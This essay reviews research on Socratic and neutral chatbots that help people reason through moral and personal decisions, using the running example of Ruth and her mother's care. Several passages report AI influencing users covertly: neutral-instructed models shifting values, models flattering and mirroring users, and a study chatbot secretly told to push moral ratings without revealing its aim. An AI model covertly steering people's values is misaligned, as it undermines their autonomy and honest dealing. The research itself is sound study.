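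Thinking about reasons can change moral judgements too. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports three experiments in which people who thought about their reasons became more likely to oppose actions that cause harm and to support actions that prevent it. People who thought about their intuitions instead showed no similar change. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to costs and benefits in only one experiment. An assistant that asks people for reasons may therefore lead them to give moral rules more weight, whether or not its designer intended this.

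All of this assumes that the person holds the view she is giving reasons for. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers, as Hall and colleagues had, but this time on political questions. They found that believing the false answers and making up reasons for them could lastingly change people's attitudes. If an assistant has misread Ruth's view, asking her for reasons could make the mistake harder to undo.

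### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that two ways of getting people to consider the opposite of their view reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One was an explicit instruction to consider the opposite, and the other was materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Their two experiments, with 150 participants, looked at how people weigh new evidence on social issues and how they check their impressions of someone's personality. They attribute the bias to people's tendency, noticed by Francis Bacon, to neglect possibilities that conflict with what they currently believe.

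That comparison makes it less likely that participants were merely trying to please the experimenter. Telling people to be unbiased makes the researcher's aim obvious, so if they had only wanted to please, it should have worked at least as well as telling them to consider the opposite. Considering the opposite also gives people something specific to do. Suppose Ruth reads a report that praises the care home. She could promise to read it fairly and then believe every word. She would probably read it more critically if the assistant asked, "Would you trust this report as much if it had said the home was unsafe?"

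The same approach could help the assistant avoid mistakes about its user. If the assistant has concluded that Ruth wants the care home mainly for her own peace of mind, it may keep asking about the phone ringing at night, and her answers will seem to confirm the conclusion. A developer could instruct it to ask a question that might show the conclusion is wrong, such as whether she would still want the move if her brother took all the night calls.

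Lord and colleagues measured bias in how people handle evidence and impressions. A person could become much fairer about both and still keep her original position, especially if the evidence supports it. Their experiments also don't show what happens when someone considers the opposite of a moral principle, where there may be no new evidence to judge.

How a person considers the other side probably matters too. Some of Bernard and colleagues' participants thought about objections to equality in order to refute them, and this made their support for equality more resistant to attack. To help Ruth take the case for the flat seriously, an assistant should ask her how it could be right and leave any rebuttal for later.

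Listing the merits of each side seems to have even less effect. In *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times*, Hatori and Bhandary (2024) asked 500 Japanese adults, early in the pandemic's second year, to describe the advantages and disadvantages of staying at home and of not doing so. On a seven-point scale, absolute support for restrictions went from 4.37 to 4.27, and absolute opposition from 3.41 to 3.36, neither a significant change. People didn't rate their understanding significantly lower either. Those who did come to feel they understood less also tended to become less extreme, but there was no comparison group, so the study can't show that the task was responsible. Ruth could likewise list the advantages and disadvantages of the care home and the flat without seriously imagining her mother doing well at home.

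## What have trials of questioning chatbots found?

In two experiments with 5,000 participants, a short conversation with a Socratic chatbot moved people with extreme political opinions towards the middle. The effect occurred mainly among people who had been unsure of their opinions, who tended to follow political leaders, or who rarely dealt with supporters of the other party. There is much less evidence about people facing personal decisions. Some prototypes have not been tested with users, and some published scores measure only the chatbot's replies.

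### How CONSIDER works

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* describes CONSIDER, which William Hohnen-Ford and colleagues at Oxford built for polarising public issues. The user first picks a topic from a fixed list that includes immigration, abortion and war, then narrows it to something concrete. Ruth might pick immigration and narrow it to whether care homes should be free to recruit staff from abroad.

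A chatbot then asks Ruth what she believes, what values or reasons lie behind the belief, and how strongly she holds it. It writes a summary, which she confirms or corrects. A second program uses the summary to invent an opponent, listing the opponent's core values, the commitments they would never give up, the claims they would make and their main reason for rejecting her view. A third program reads both documents and argues the opponent's side with her. It also asks her questions to try to find out whether she and the opponent disagree about facts (would local carers' wages fall?) or values (should a country put its own workers first?). Other programs then analyse the transcript and show her the results.

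One language model could do all of this in a single conversation, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues expected it to make a poor opponent. Language models tend to please users and copy their wording. If Ruth said that only people who dislike foreigners would object, a model improvising its replies might start arguing as someone who dislikes foreigners, and she would learn nothing from beating it. A profile written beforehand gives the opponent reasons that don't depend on Ruth's wording.

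However, the separation doesn't protect her from a bad summary. Every later stage relies on the summary, and the only check on it is her approval. That check is weak if people will defend opinions they never gave, as Hall and colleagues found.

CONSIDER is only partly a Socratic assistant, because it argues as well as asking questions. It argues against everyone, which is a kind of equal treatment if it argues equally well against all of them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues aren't sure it does, because language models have political and moral biases that may limit the opponents they can invent. The program also can't look anything up, although checking facts was the first job on Lara and Deckers's list. If Ruth quotes a false statistic, it can ask what would follow if the figure were right, but it can't tell her that the figure is wrong.

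Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. People might come to prefer arguing with a machine because they won't lose friends over it. They might adopt the program's summary of their values instead of working out their own. Some might treat the conversation as a contest, and others might hold their views more firmly, because attacking a view that is part of someone's identity can strengthen it. The conversation could also distress vulnerable users. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues had not yet tested whether any of this happens, or whether CONSIDER helps people understand their own values better.

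In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed whatever they said, supported it, or stayed balanced. People who talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more in the discussion, but they trusted the chatbot less. People who talked to the supportive chatbot were more agreeable to the next person they talked to.

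The format of the conversation may also matter. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI opened with a provocative statement of its position, then either kept trying to win the argument or looked for common ground. Which approach it took affected how people's attitudes towards the opposing group changed. CONSIDER's designers instruct it to aim at understanding, but the user may still want to win the argument.

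### Reflecti-Mate and people's own decisions

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that is closer to what Ruth needs. The 128 participants were in the middle of a big decision, such as whether to change jobs, have a child or care for a family member. They first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked for at least ten turns with the chatbot, which asked questions without giving advice.

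The program sorts a person's thoughts into internal ones (feelings and values), external ones (facts, constraints and other people), experiential ones (things that have happened to them or to people they know) and a remainder. It also counts elaborations, which are the reasons or details a person attaches to a thought. The score for each category is the number of thoughts plus the number of elaborations:

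S = thoughts + elaborations

Dividing S by the number of thoughts gives the average depth.

Suppose Ruth writes that her mother isn't safe, because she'll fall again and nobody will be there. She adds that the flat is freezing and that her mother wants to stay. These are three external thoughts with two elaborations, so S is 5 and the average depth is about 1.7. She also writes that she feels awful, because she made a promise, and that she can't bear the phone ringing. These are two internal thoughts with one elaboration, so S is 3 and the average depth is 1.5. She writes nothing from experience, so that category scores 0.

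At each turn the program either explores or goes deeper, with a set probability for each. To explore, it asks a scripted question from a neglected category, such as what experiences Ruth or people she knows have had with care homes. To go deeper, it picks a thought with few elaborations and has a language model write a follow-up, perhaps about the cold flat. If a thought has already produced short answers, the program becomes less likely to return to it. The count gives equal weight to the cold flat and her mother's wishes, and it doesn't show whether Ruth left something out because she forgot it or because it doesn't matter.

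Half of the participants talked to a plain chatbot instead. It ran on the same language model and had instructions to broaden and deepen people's thinking by "integrating their head, heart, and gut", but it kept no record of their thoughts. Among Reflecti-Mate users, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them with this integration, compared with 44% of plain chatbot users. Most people in both groups agreed that the questions had helped them elaborate on their thoughts (72% and 79%), and the difference wasn't significant.

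Tarvirdians and colleagues also counted words that a standard dictionary associates with analysis, emotion and intuition. The plain chatbot's users wrote mainly in analytical language. Reflecti-Mate's users scored half a standard deviation lower than they did on analytical language, about a third higher on emotional language and about a quarter higher on intuitive language. The researchers had told the plain chatbot to be neutral, avoid leading questions and introduce no new viewpoints. It never recommended a choice, but it still seems to have led people with different habits to talk about their lives in the same way.

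The word counts are weaker evidence that Reflecti-Mate helped people think more broadly. The measure of intuition counts past-tense verbs and words for seeing, hearing and feeling, but Reflecti-Mate's scripted questions include "what does your heart want?" and questions about past experiences. Anyone who answers a question about the past will use the past tense, whether or not they are thinking intuitively.

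Tarvirdians and colleagues also argue that Reflecti-Mate preserved people's own styles of reasoning while the plain chatbot flattened them. They cite 24 people whose first, unaided text used many intuitive words. With the plain chatbot, these people's intuitive language fell by 0.80 on a standardised scale, which the researchers call a collapse. It also fell with Reflecti-Mate, though intuition remained the most prominent style in that group. The effect size, which compares the change with how much scores vary, was larger with Reflecti-Mate (1.86) than with the plain chatbot (1.60). People picked for an extreme score on one text usually score closer to the average on the next, so much of both falls may have had nothing to do with either chatbot.

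The researchers didn't ask anyone to reach a decision, so the trial can't show whether people chose differently or were happier with their choices. Ten people across the two groups, about 8% of participants, were frustrated that the chatbot only asked questions, and some had expected advice. That is fewer than Lara's worries about constant questioning might suggest, but the participants were paid volunteers, and the count includes only those who commented.

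A later version, described in *Why This and Not That?* (2026), lets users help decide where the questions go. The program stops at the points where it would normally change the subject without telling the user. It describes the pattern it has noticed and asks the user what the pattern means and how they want to continue. It might tell Ruth that she has mentioned many practical matters and nothing from experience. She could answer that she has never known anyone in a care home, or that she has and would rather not discuss it. The program never reveals which direction it would have chosen, so she can't simply agree with it.

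Some questioning chatbots also give answers. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) describes an early one that helped students considering graduate school work out their research interests. It answered their questions about a professor and ended each message with a question for them to reflect on. Its designers drew on "saying-is-believing", people's tendency to come to believe what they hear themselves say. That may help a student who needs to commit to a subject, but when someone is trying to find out what she already values, it is a reason to be careful about what the questions get her to say.

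### The deliberation.io experiments

The best evidence that Socratic questions change opinions comes from deliberation.io, an online platform for public discussion built by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues describe it in *DELIBERATION.IO* as a set of modules that an organiser can combine. One module asks participants a series of Socratic questions about their opinions. Others show them how everyone else answered or let them vote on each other's comments.

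Enríquez, a political economist at Stanford, reports two experiments on the platform in *Beyond argumentation* (2025). The first was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. In *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, Braley (2025) registered a plan to randomly assign 1,500 people to five conditions, with 300 in each.

| Condition | What participants did | What the comparison helps rule out |
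|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered a chatbot's open questions about their argument | |
| Reflective paragraph | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI | Thinking and writing alone |
| Emotion regulation | Discussed their feelings about the issue with a chatbot, which helped them take a calmer view | Calming down, or having a chatbot's attention |
| Grammar correction | Had a chatbot tidy up their writing | Using AI, or writing more clearly |
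| Waiting | Waited two minutes for a page to load | The passage of time |

The researchers also offered some participants a bonus for a thoughtful argument, either a dollar or a one-in-ten chance of ten dollars. Participants marked their position on a slider from −5 to +5, voted on comments the researchers had written, and decided whether to donate to a non-profit.

The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than the paragraph, the emotional conversation or the grammar correction. People who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between, but that should happen in every group, so it can't explain a difference between them.

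This result is surprising given the experiments on giving reasons. Fernbach and colleagues found that listing reasons didn't change opinions, and Crawford and Ruscio found that justifying beliefs strengthened them. Enríquez's chatbot also prompted people to state their supporting arguments, yet their positions softened. His analysis of the transcripts suggests that this was linked to considering other perspectives more, and that the quality of people's arguments didn't account for it. Someone writing alone can stop after her best reason, but a chatbot's follow-up question may lead her to think of someone who would disagree, which is closer to considering the opposite.

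Lara and Deckers intended their assistant to improve people's judgements by improving their reasoning, but here the opinions changed in another way. The transcripts also can't prove that considering other perspectives caused the change, because people who were already wavering may have been more willing both to mention the other side and to move towards it.

The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction. The topics were abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They were also more willing than the grammar-correction group to donate across party lines, and less willing to endorse extreme comments. The donations are useful evidence because donors have to give something up, whereas people can move a slider just to please a researcher.

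The effects were largest on abortion. This doesn't fit well with Sloman and Vives's theory that opinions based on protected values resist this kind of treatment, since abortion is a standard example of an issue involving such values. But abortion was also the issue on which supporters of the two parties agreed most at the start, so the questions may have worked best where people already had some common ground to notice.

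A month later, some of the effects had lasted and others hadn't. Participants' views hardly changed on issues they hadn't discussed with the chatbot. Lara hoped that SocrAI would train people to reason well without it, and better reasoning should presumably carry over to other subjects. But the researchers expected the paragraph or the Socratic dialogue to take only two minutes on average, the same as the wait, while conversations in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* had a median length of 16.3 minutes. Two minutes of questions about guns may be too little to teach anyone a habit of mind, so the result is only weak evidence against a longer course of questioning.

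A statistically significant effect can also be small. The researchers calculated that with 1,500 people they could detect a difference of roughly 6 to 10 percentage points in the share who shifted. They planned to recruit 4,000 for the second experiment, enough to detect smaller differences. Braley's plan reached the registry on 26 February 2025, but the listed dates for the first intervention were 6 to 28 February. If those dates are right, the researchers registered the plan when most of that period was over, so the plan offers less protection than usual against choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

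According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), officials in Washington, D.C., used the platform in July 2025 at a public meeting about AI in government. Enríquez told the newspaper that the city's government gave technology a high priority but didn't know how the public felt about it. If organisers include the Socratic module in such a meeting and record opinions only afterwards, they will learn how participants feel after two minutes of questioning. Recording opinions beforehand as well would show whether their opinions changed.

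### The people who moved

Enríquez found that moderation occurred mainly among people who had low initial confidence, had little contact with the other party and were easily swayed by signals from politicians and other prominent people about what their supporters should think.

One explanation reflects well on the chatbot. Someone who has borrowed an opinion from her party, has never had to defend it and knows nobody who disagrees can gain a lot from a few good questions. On this account, her confidence was low because she had never worked out what she thought, and her position became less extreme once she did. The questions would have freed her from the politicians' influence, and the people whose views barely changed would already have thought them through.

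The same pattern would appear if she were now taking her cues from the chatbot. People who pick up cues from politicians may pick them up from a chatbot too, and its questions provide plenty. A chatbot that keeps asking someone about her reasons for a strong view may give her the impression that the view is too strong. Grammar correction gives no such hint, so we can't tell from the second experiment whether people reflected or deferred. The donations make it less likely that people were just being polite, but someone who sincerely defers to a chatbot will also donate accordingly. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues make a similar point about scales, which can't show whether a person who moves from 7 to 4 has reconsidered, got tired or given in to an authority.

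Each explanation may be true of only some people. A useful test would vary which view the questions steer people toward. If the same unconfident people moved toward that view each time, they would be following the chatbot.

Participants reported the same sense of agency whether they had talked to the Socratic chatbot or the grammar corrector, which shows that they didn't feel pushed. Enríquez takes this to suggest that the chatbot preserved their autonomy, but we would expect the same result from a chatbot that influenced people without their noticing. The people in Hall and colleagues' experiment who argued for the reverse of their own answers presumably felt in charge of their opinions too.

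People who seek help with their values, as Ruth did because she wasn't sure, are probably less confident than people whom a researcher pays to discuss voter identification. If low confidence makes people easier to persuade, the effects on real users could be larger than the averages in these experiments. They could also be smaller, because Ruth knows her mother far better than most people know gun law.

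A related study on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, summarised in MIT GOV/LAB's *Generative AI and Democracy Reading Group Presents Their Research*, had less success. Some participants had a Socratic dialogue about their assumptions and reasoning, and others considered the issue from the perspective of someone with the opposite view. Compared with a control group, the Socratic dialogue reduced support for comments opposing DEI, while the perspective exercise made no significant difference. Neither changed people's overall position. The dialogue's effect wasn't neutral unless support for comments in favour of DEI fell by a similar amount.

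### Comparison with chatbots that try to persuade

Chatbots that openly try to change people's minds can also make their views more moderate. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* describes an experiment with 811 people in which a chatbot persuaded people to take more moderate positions on US support for Ukraine. It reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points, and the effects were still there a month later. However, the comparison chatbot confirmed what people already thought. If this made their views more extreme, the persuasive chatbot would have looked more effective than it was.

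Conversation may add little to persuasion. Argyle (2025) reports that four kinds of persuasive AI all changed people's attitudes, but tailoring the message or interacting with the person did not work much better than one generic message. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes the two interactive versions. In one, participants had to exchange six turns with a chatbot that gave counterarguments and asked follow-up questions. The other was a motivational interview, a counselling technique for drawing out a person's own reasons to change.

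Enríquez's experiments had no group that read a short, fair statement of the other side's case. If the Socratic chatbot worked by making people consider other perspectives, reading such a statement might have done the same. Questioning could still be preferable because, as Landes and colleagues argue, people understand a point better when they see it for themselves. But the experiments' measures of moderation don't test whether people understood better.

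People with more moderate opinions also don't necessarily get along better with their opponents. Argyle found that persuasive messages affected people's attitudes more strongly and consistently than the respect they showed political opponents. Enríquez's participants became more willing to donate across party lines, which is more encouraging, though giving money to a cause is different from respecting its supporters.

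### Tests without users

Researchers can also test a moral assistant by grading what it writes. This is quick and inexpensive, and it can reveal bad reasoning before anyone relies on the model, but it can't measure how the model's replies affect readers.

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, built a benchmark called AMAeval because most earlier tests assessed only a model's final moral verdict, which could be right for bad reasons. In their framework, the model receives a dilemma, lists the possible actions and predicts the consequences of each. It then turns abstract values into instructions for the situation and checks whether the consequences comply with them. In Ruth's case, loyalty might become "don't move her without her agreement" or "don't leave her where she could lie on the floor all night", and the rest of the analysis would depend on which instruction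 the model chose.

The researchers tested only models whose files anyone can download. The models' performance varied considerably, and they were particularly weak at abductive moral reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation or interpretation when the premises don't prove it. Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect score would show only that a model can write a good moral analysis. If it gave Ruth that analysis, she would be in much the same position as the passive user whom Lara and Deckers complained about.

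*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) comes closer to testing questions by comparing four chatbot personas: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar" meant to combine the strengths of the other three. The study had no human participants. Five language models each played all four personas in six scenarios, producing 120 conversations in which the user's lines came from a script. The reported sample of N = 360 counts the models' replies, three per conversation.

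Coders rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotion, neutrality about values, constructive challenge and building a relationship. The researchers averaged the six ratings for each persona and multiplied the result by a "balance" score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the ratings' standard deviation to their average.

| Persona | Average rating | Balance | Final score |
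|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic questioner | **5.950** | 0.773 | 4.599 |
| Guardian angel | 5.917 | 0.822 | 4.864 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.639 | **0.951** | **5.363** |
| Rational counsellor | 4.022 | 0.777 | 3.125 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the virtue exemplar is the best assistant and should be the default, although the Socratic questioner had the highest average rating. The Socratic questioner ranked third only because its ratings were uneven. It did very well at supporting autonomy and helping with thinking, but badly at responding to emotion. Whether that should count against it depends on what the user wants. Lara deliberately made SocrAI unemotional so that people wouldn't become attached to it.

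The ratings depend heavily on one person. Two coders rated about a fifth of the conversations together to calibrate their judgements, and the principal researcher rated the rest alone. Wu and colleagues removed the names of the personas and models from the transcripts, but a coder could still recognise a persona that answers everything with a question.

Some replies that a user might experience as pressure also score highly under the coding scheme. In one scenario, an employee has discovered fraud and is afraid of losing their job if they report it. In the scheme's example of constructive challenge, the chatbot accepts that this risk is real, then asks what staying silent might do to the person's integrity and long-term reputation. A coder would give that reply a high mark for challenge, but the employee could reasonably take it as advice to report the fraud.

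## How can an assistant that takes no side still steer?

An assistant can change what a person treats as important without recommending anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) found such a change after chats lasting at most about ten minutes with three commercial chatbots instructed not to take sides.

### The Value Compass experiment

Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. One person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city their partner liked. An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours from home, where they paid half the rent and provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability. In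 all three, the person's own interests conflicted with what they might owe others.

Participants dealt with three dilemmas, the first and last without AI. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a fixed text, with 50 people in each group. The three models had identical instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and never to promote a value, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every chat opened with the same prewritten message containing the question "what are the main things worth weighing here?" Participants then typed whatever they liked, and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The same three models generated the fixed text, which restated considerations already in the post.

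After each piece of advice, participants answered a third of the Schwartz questionnaire that Yun and colleagues used, with different questions each time. Rahman and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups of values: openness to change (such as independence), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others). They then calculated a score for personal focus:

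Personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

Each name stands for a person's average rating of that group on a six-point scale, and the 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions about the first two groups. A result above zero means the person gives more weight to their own interests than to their relations with others.

All four groups started slightly below zero. The three groups that talked to a model were above zero afterward, and they had moved significantly further than the group that read the fixed text.

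| Model | Extra shift towards personal focus (points) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Nearly all of this came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, the importance people give to getting ahead. Their ratings of concern for others hardly changed. According to Rahman and colleagues, the shifts were about as large as those in experiments designed to change people's values.

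By the next task, the chat groups no longer differed detectably from the control group. The chat groups had dropped back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, but a 0.11-point rise in the control group accounts for about a third of the narrowing. All four groups ended the session more focused on personal values than they started, perhaps because they had spent half an hour on dilemmas about personal ambition. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small remaining effect of the chats.

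A shift that fades within minutes can still matter if the person makes the decision during those minutes. Rahman and colleagues argue that the values active when someone makes a judgement are the best predictors of it. But they didn't score which course of action people advised, so their experiment can't show that the chats led more people to say "take the job". *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) suggests that such effects are unreliable. People who talked to a model programmed with duty-based ethics became more inclined to judge by duties, and this shift was associated with more negative views of the policies in the study. A model programmed to favour the best overall outcome also changed how people tended to judge, but their views on the policies didn't change systematically.

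### What the experiment leaves open

The participants were advising strangers. Ruth has known her mother all her life, so a few messages may do little to change how much she cares about her mother. But Ruth might also talk for much longer and reveal more about herself, which would give an assistant more chances to influence her. Rahman and colleagues didn't vary or measure personal stakes, so Ruth could be either easier or harder to influence than the participants.

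People in the chat groups also spent longer on the middle task, typically 12 to 14 minutes, compared with 9 for the control group, who read instead. Thinking about somebody's promotion for several more minutes might make ambition seem more important, whether the conversation is with a person or an AI.

For anyone interested in Socratic assistants, the experiment's most serious limit is that the models didn't only ask questions. The ready-made message was a request for considerations, and the models' typical first replies ran from 87 words (Gemini) to 191 (Claude). The models could also bring up points that weren't in the post, which the fixed text couldn't. So the experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can shift people's priorities without recommending anything, but it doesn't show that questions alone would do so.

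It's also unclear why people shifted towards personal focus. Rahman and colleagues point to research showing that commercial models' answers tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and all three models moved people in nearly the same direction. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Another possible explanation is that anyone who helps a stranger with a dilemma has to ask what the stranger wants, and a longer conversation probably spends more time on that.

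Participants couldn't have warned the researchers. They rated all three models favourably, and these ratings didn't predict whose values shifted.

### Chatbots with a hidden target

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that sounded neutral but wasn't. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the acts again.

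In half of the conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. It was told to lower ratings above 5 by asking about things like the person's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the damage could be repaired, and to raise ratings below 5 by asking about foreseeable harm, lasting consequences and who else might suffer. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot had to stay calm and respectful, end each turn with a question and never reveal which way it was pushing. In the other half, it discussed harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

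Among the 26 people in the main comparison of both directions, ratings that the chatbot tried to raise rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44, and were 4.67 two weeks later. Among all 47 people who completed the follow-up, ratings that it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98, and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Average ratings hardly changed after the chats about cats and dogs.

The chatbot's target nearly always lay towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway (regression to the mean). The overall average for the control chats can hide this drift, because falls in high ratings cancel out rises in low ones. Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed straight after the chat, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect, although the downward shift was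 only just significant.

The two-week result is much less certain. By then, control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered had barely changed since. Teng and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in control ratings means that some of the difference the chatbot made may have disappeared. To measure what remained, the researchers would need to compare the full two-week change with the change in control ratings that started equally high or low.

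The control chats also gave participants no reason to reconsider the manager or the teacher. Enríquez's Socratic chatbot moderated extreme opinions without aiming for a particular view. Some of the shift in Hong Kong may therefore have come from thinking about the act for five minutes, regardless of which way the chatbot was pushing.

The researchers also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found both kinds of chat equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is pushing them and still like that person.

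A better design chooses the direction of persuasion at random, whatever the person thinks at the start. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, with 336 Americans considering defence spending. Their chatbots presented the same facts and asked open-ended questions, but one was told to persuade people to cut the budget, one to persuade them to increase it, and one to stay neutral. People's budget preferences, on an eight-point scale, fell by 0.44 with the chatbot that argued for cuts and rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for an increase. Regression to the mean can't explain that difference, because the direction was chosen at random.

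Preferences also fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot. This shift may be chance, since it wasn't significant after Wise and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but they also couldn't detect a difference between the neutral chatbot and the one arguing for cuts. A balanced conversation about a budget naturally turns to what else the money could buy. One conservative who talked to the neutral chatbot went from 7 to 5 and said education and public health were important too.

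Explicit advice can have a far larger effect. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read an answer ChatGPT had given in 2022. When the answer included reasons, 70% of those who read advice to push said that pushing was right, compared with 27% of those who read advice against it. When the researchers deleted the reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%, which wasn't a significant change. ChatGPT has since stopped taking a side on this dilemma. But if people will follow a recommendation without reasons, they might also follow one they think they detect behind an assistant's questions.

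### What the assistant asks about

An assistant with time for only a few questions has to leave out most of a problem. Suppose six considerations matter to Ruth. Those marked plus favour the care home, and those marked minus favour the flat.

| Consideration | Weight |
|---|---|
| Her mother could lie on the floor all night | +3 |
| Her mother is lonely | +2 |
| The flat is cold | +1 |
| The care home is expensive | −1 |
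| Ruth made a promise | −2 |
| Her mother wants to stay | −3 |

The weights add up to zero, so Ruth is evenly torn. Suppose that each consideration the assistant asks about counts double because it is fresh in her mind. If the assistant asks about the night on the floor and the expense, the total is 6 + 2 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 3 = +2, and Ruth leans towards the care home. If it asks about the cold and her mother's wishes, the total is 3 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 − 6 = −2, and she leans towards the flat. Each interview has one question for each side, so anyone who checked by counting questions would call both balanced.

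There are nine ways to pick one question from each side. Three of them push Ruth towards the home, three push her towards the flat and three leave her where she was. An assistant that picked at random would be neutral on average across many people like Ruth, but it would still push two in three of them one way or the other.

The assistant could stay balanced by asking about the consideration that matters most to Ruth on each side, but it would have to know beforehand how much each one matters to her, which is what the interview is supposed to find out. It could also ask about all six considerations, if Ruth had the patience. Even then, it could only ask about considerations that had occurred to it or to her, and neither the list in her head nor the one above includes the possibility that her brother could take some of the nights.

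Doubling is a simplification. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that recently raised ideas influence later judgements and that this influence fades, which fits the rise and fall in their own results. But a question can also reduce the weight a person gives a consideration. If the assistant asks about the night on the floor and Ruth remembers that pendant alarms exist, her worst fear may count for less.

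### The order of the questions

Two assistants can ask the same questions in a different order and leave people with different views. The best evidence comes from pairs of imaginary cases, such as two about a runaway trolley. In one, you can save five people by switching the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can save the five by pushing a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will kill the stranger. Most people accept the switch and reject the push, but how they judge the switch depends on which case they see first.

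Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people saw moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone pushes or drops a person in front of the trolley. The push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when second. Of the participants who saw the switch first, 24% rated the two acts the same, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first.

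To give half the participants a chance to correct for this, the researchers told them to think about arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order mattered just as much to them. It also mattered just as much to philosophers who called themselves experts on these cases, or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

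Ruth's assistant ordered its questions this way when it got her to defend her son's freedom before asking about her mother's. If it had first asked whether a family should step in when someone they love keeps getting hurt, Ruth would probably have thought of her mother's falls and said yes. She might then have had to explain why she lets her son climb, and she could have finished the conversation more worried about him and no less sure about the care home.

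The order of cases might also affect the principles a person takes away from a conversation. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that the first experiment ended with a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push first. When the researchers arranged two pairs of cases to favour the doctrine, 70% endorsed it, compared with 28% when they arranged them the other way.

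The follow-up didn't replicate this result. In it, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that differences between the two questionnaires may explain this. The effect on principles is still uncertain, though the effect on judgements about cases is well supported.

A designer can expect the order of an assistant's questions to affect people's answers without knowing in which direction, which makes the effect hard to correct for. The usual explanation for order effects is that people try to be consistent, which should move the second answer towards the first. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 people, mostly without legal training, decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. Order changed the decisions in one case of a pair but not the other,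 and in some pairs the second answer moved away from the first. Another explanation is that the first case draws attention to something people would otherwise have overlooked in the second, but the effect didn't appear when the researchers made that information more prominent by other means.

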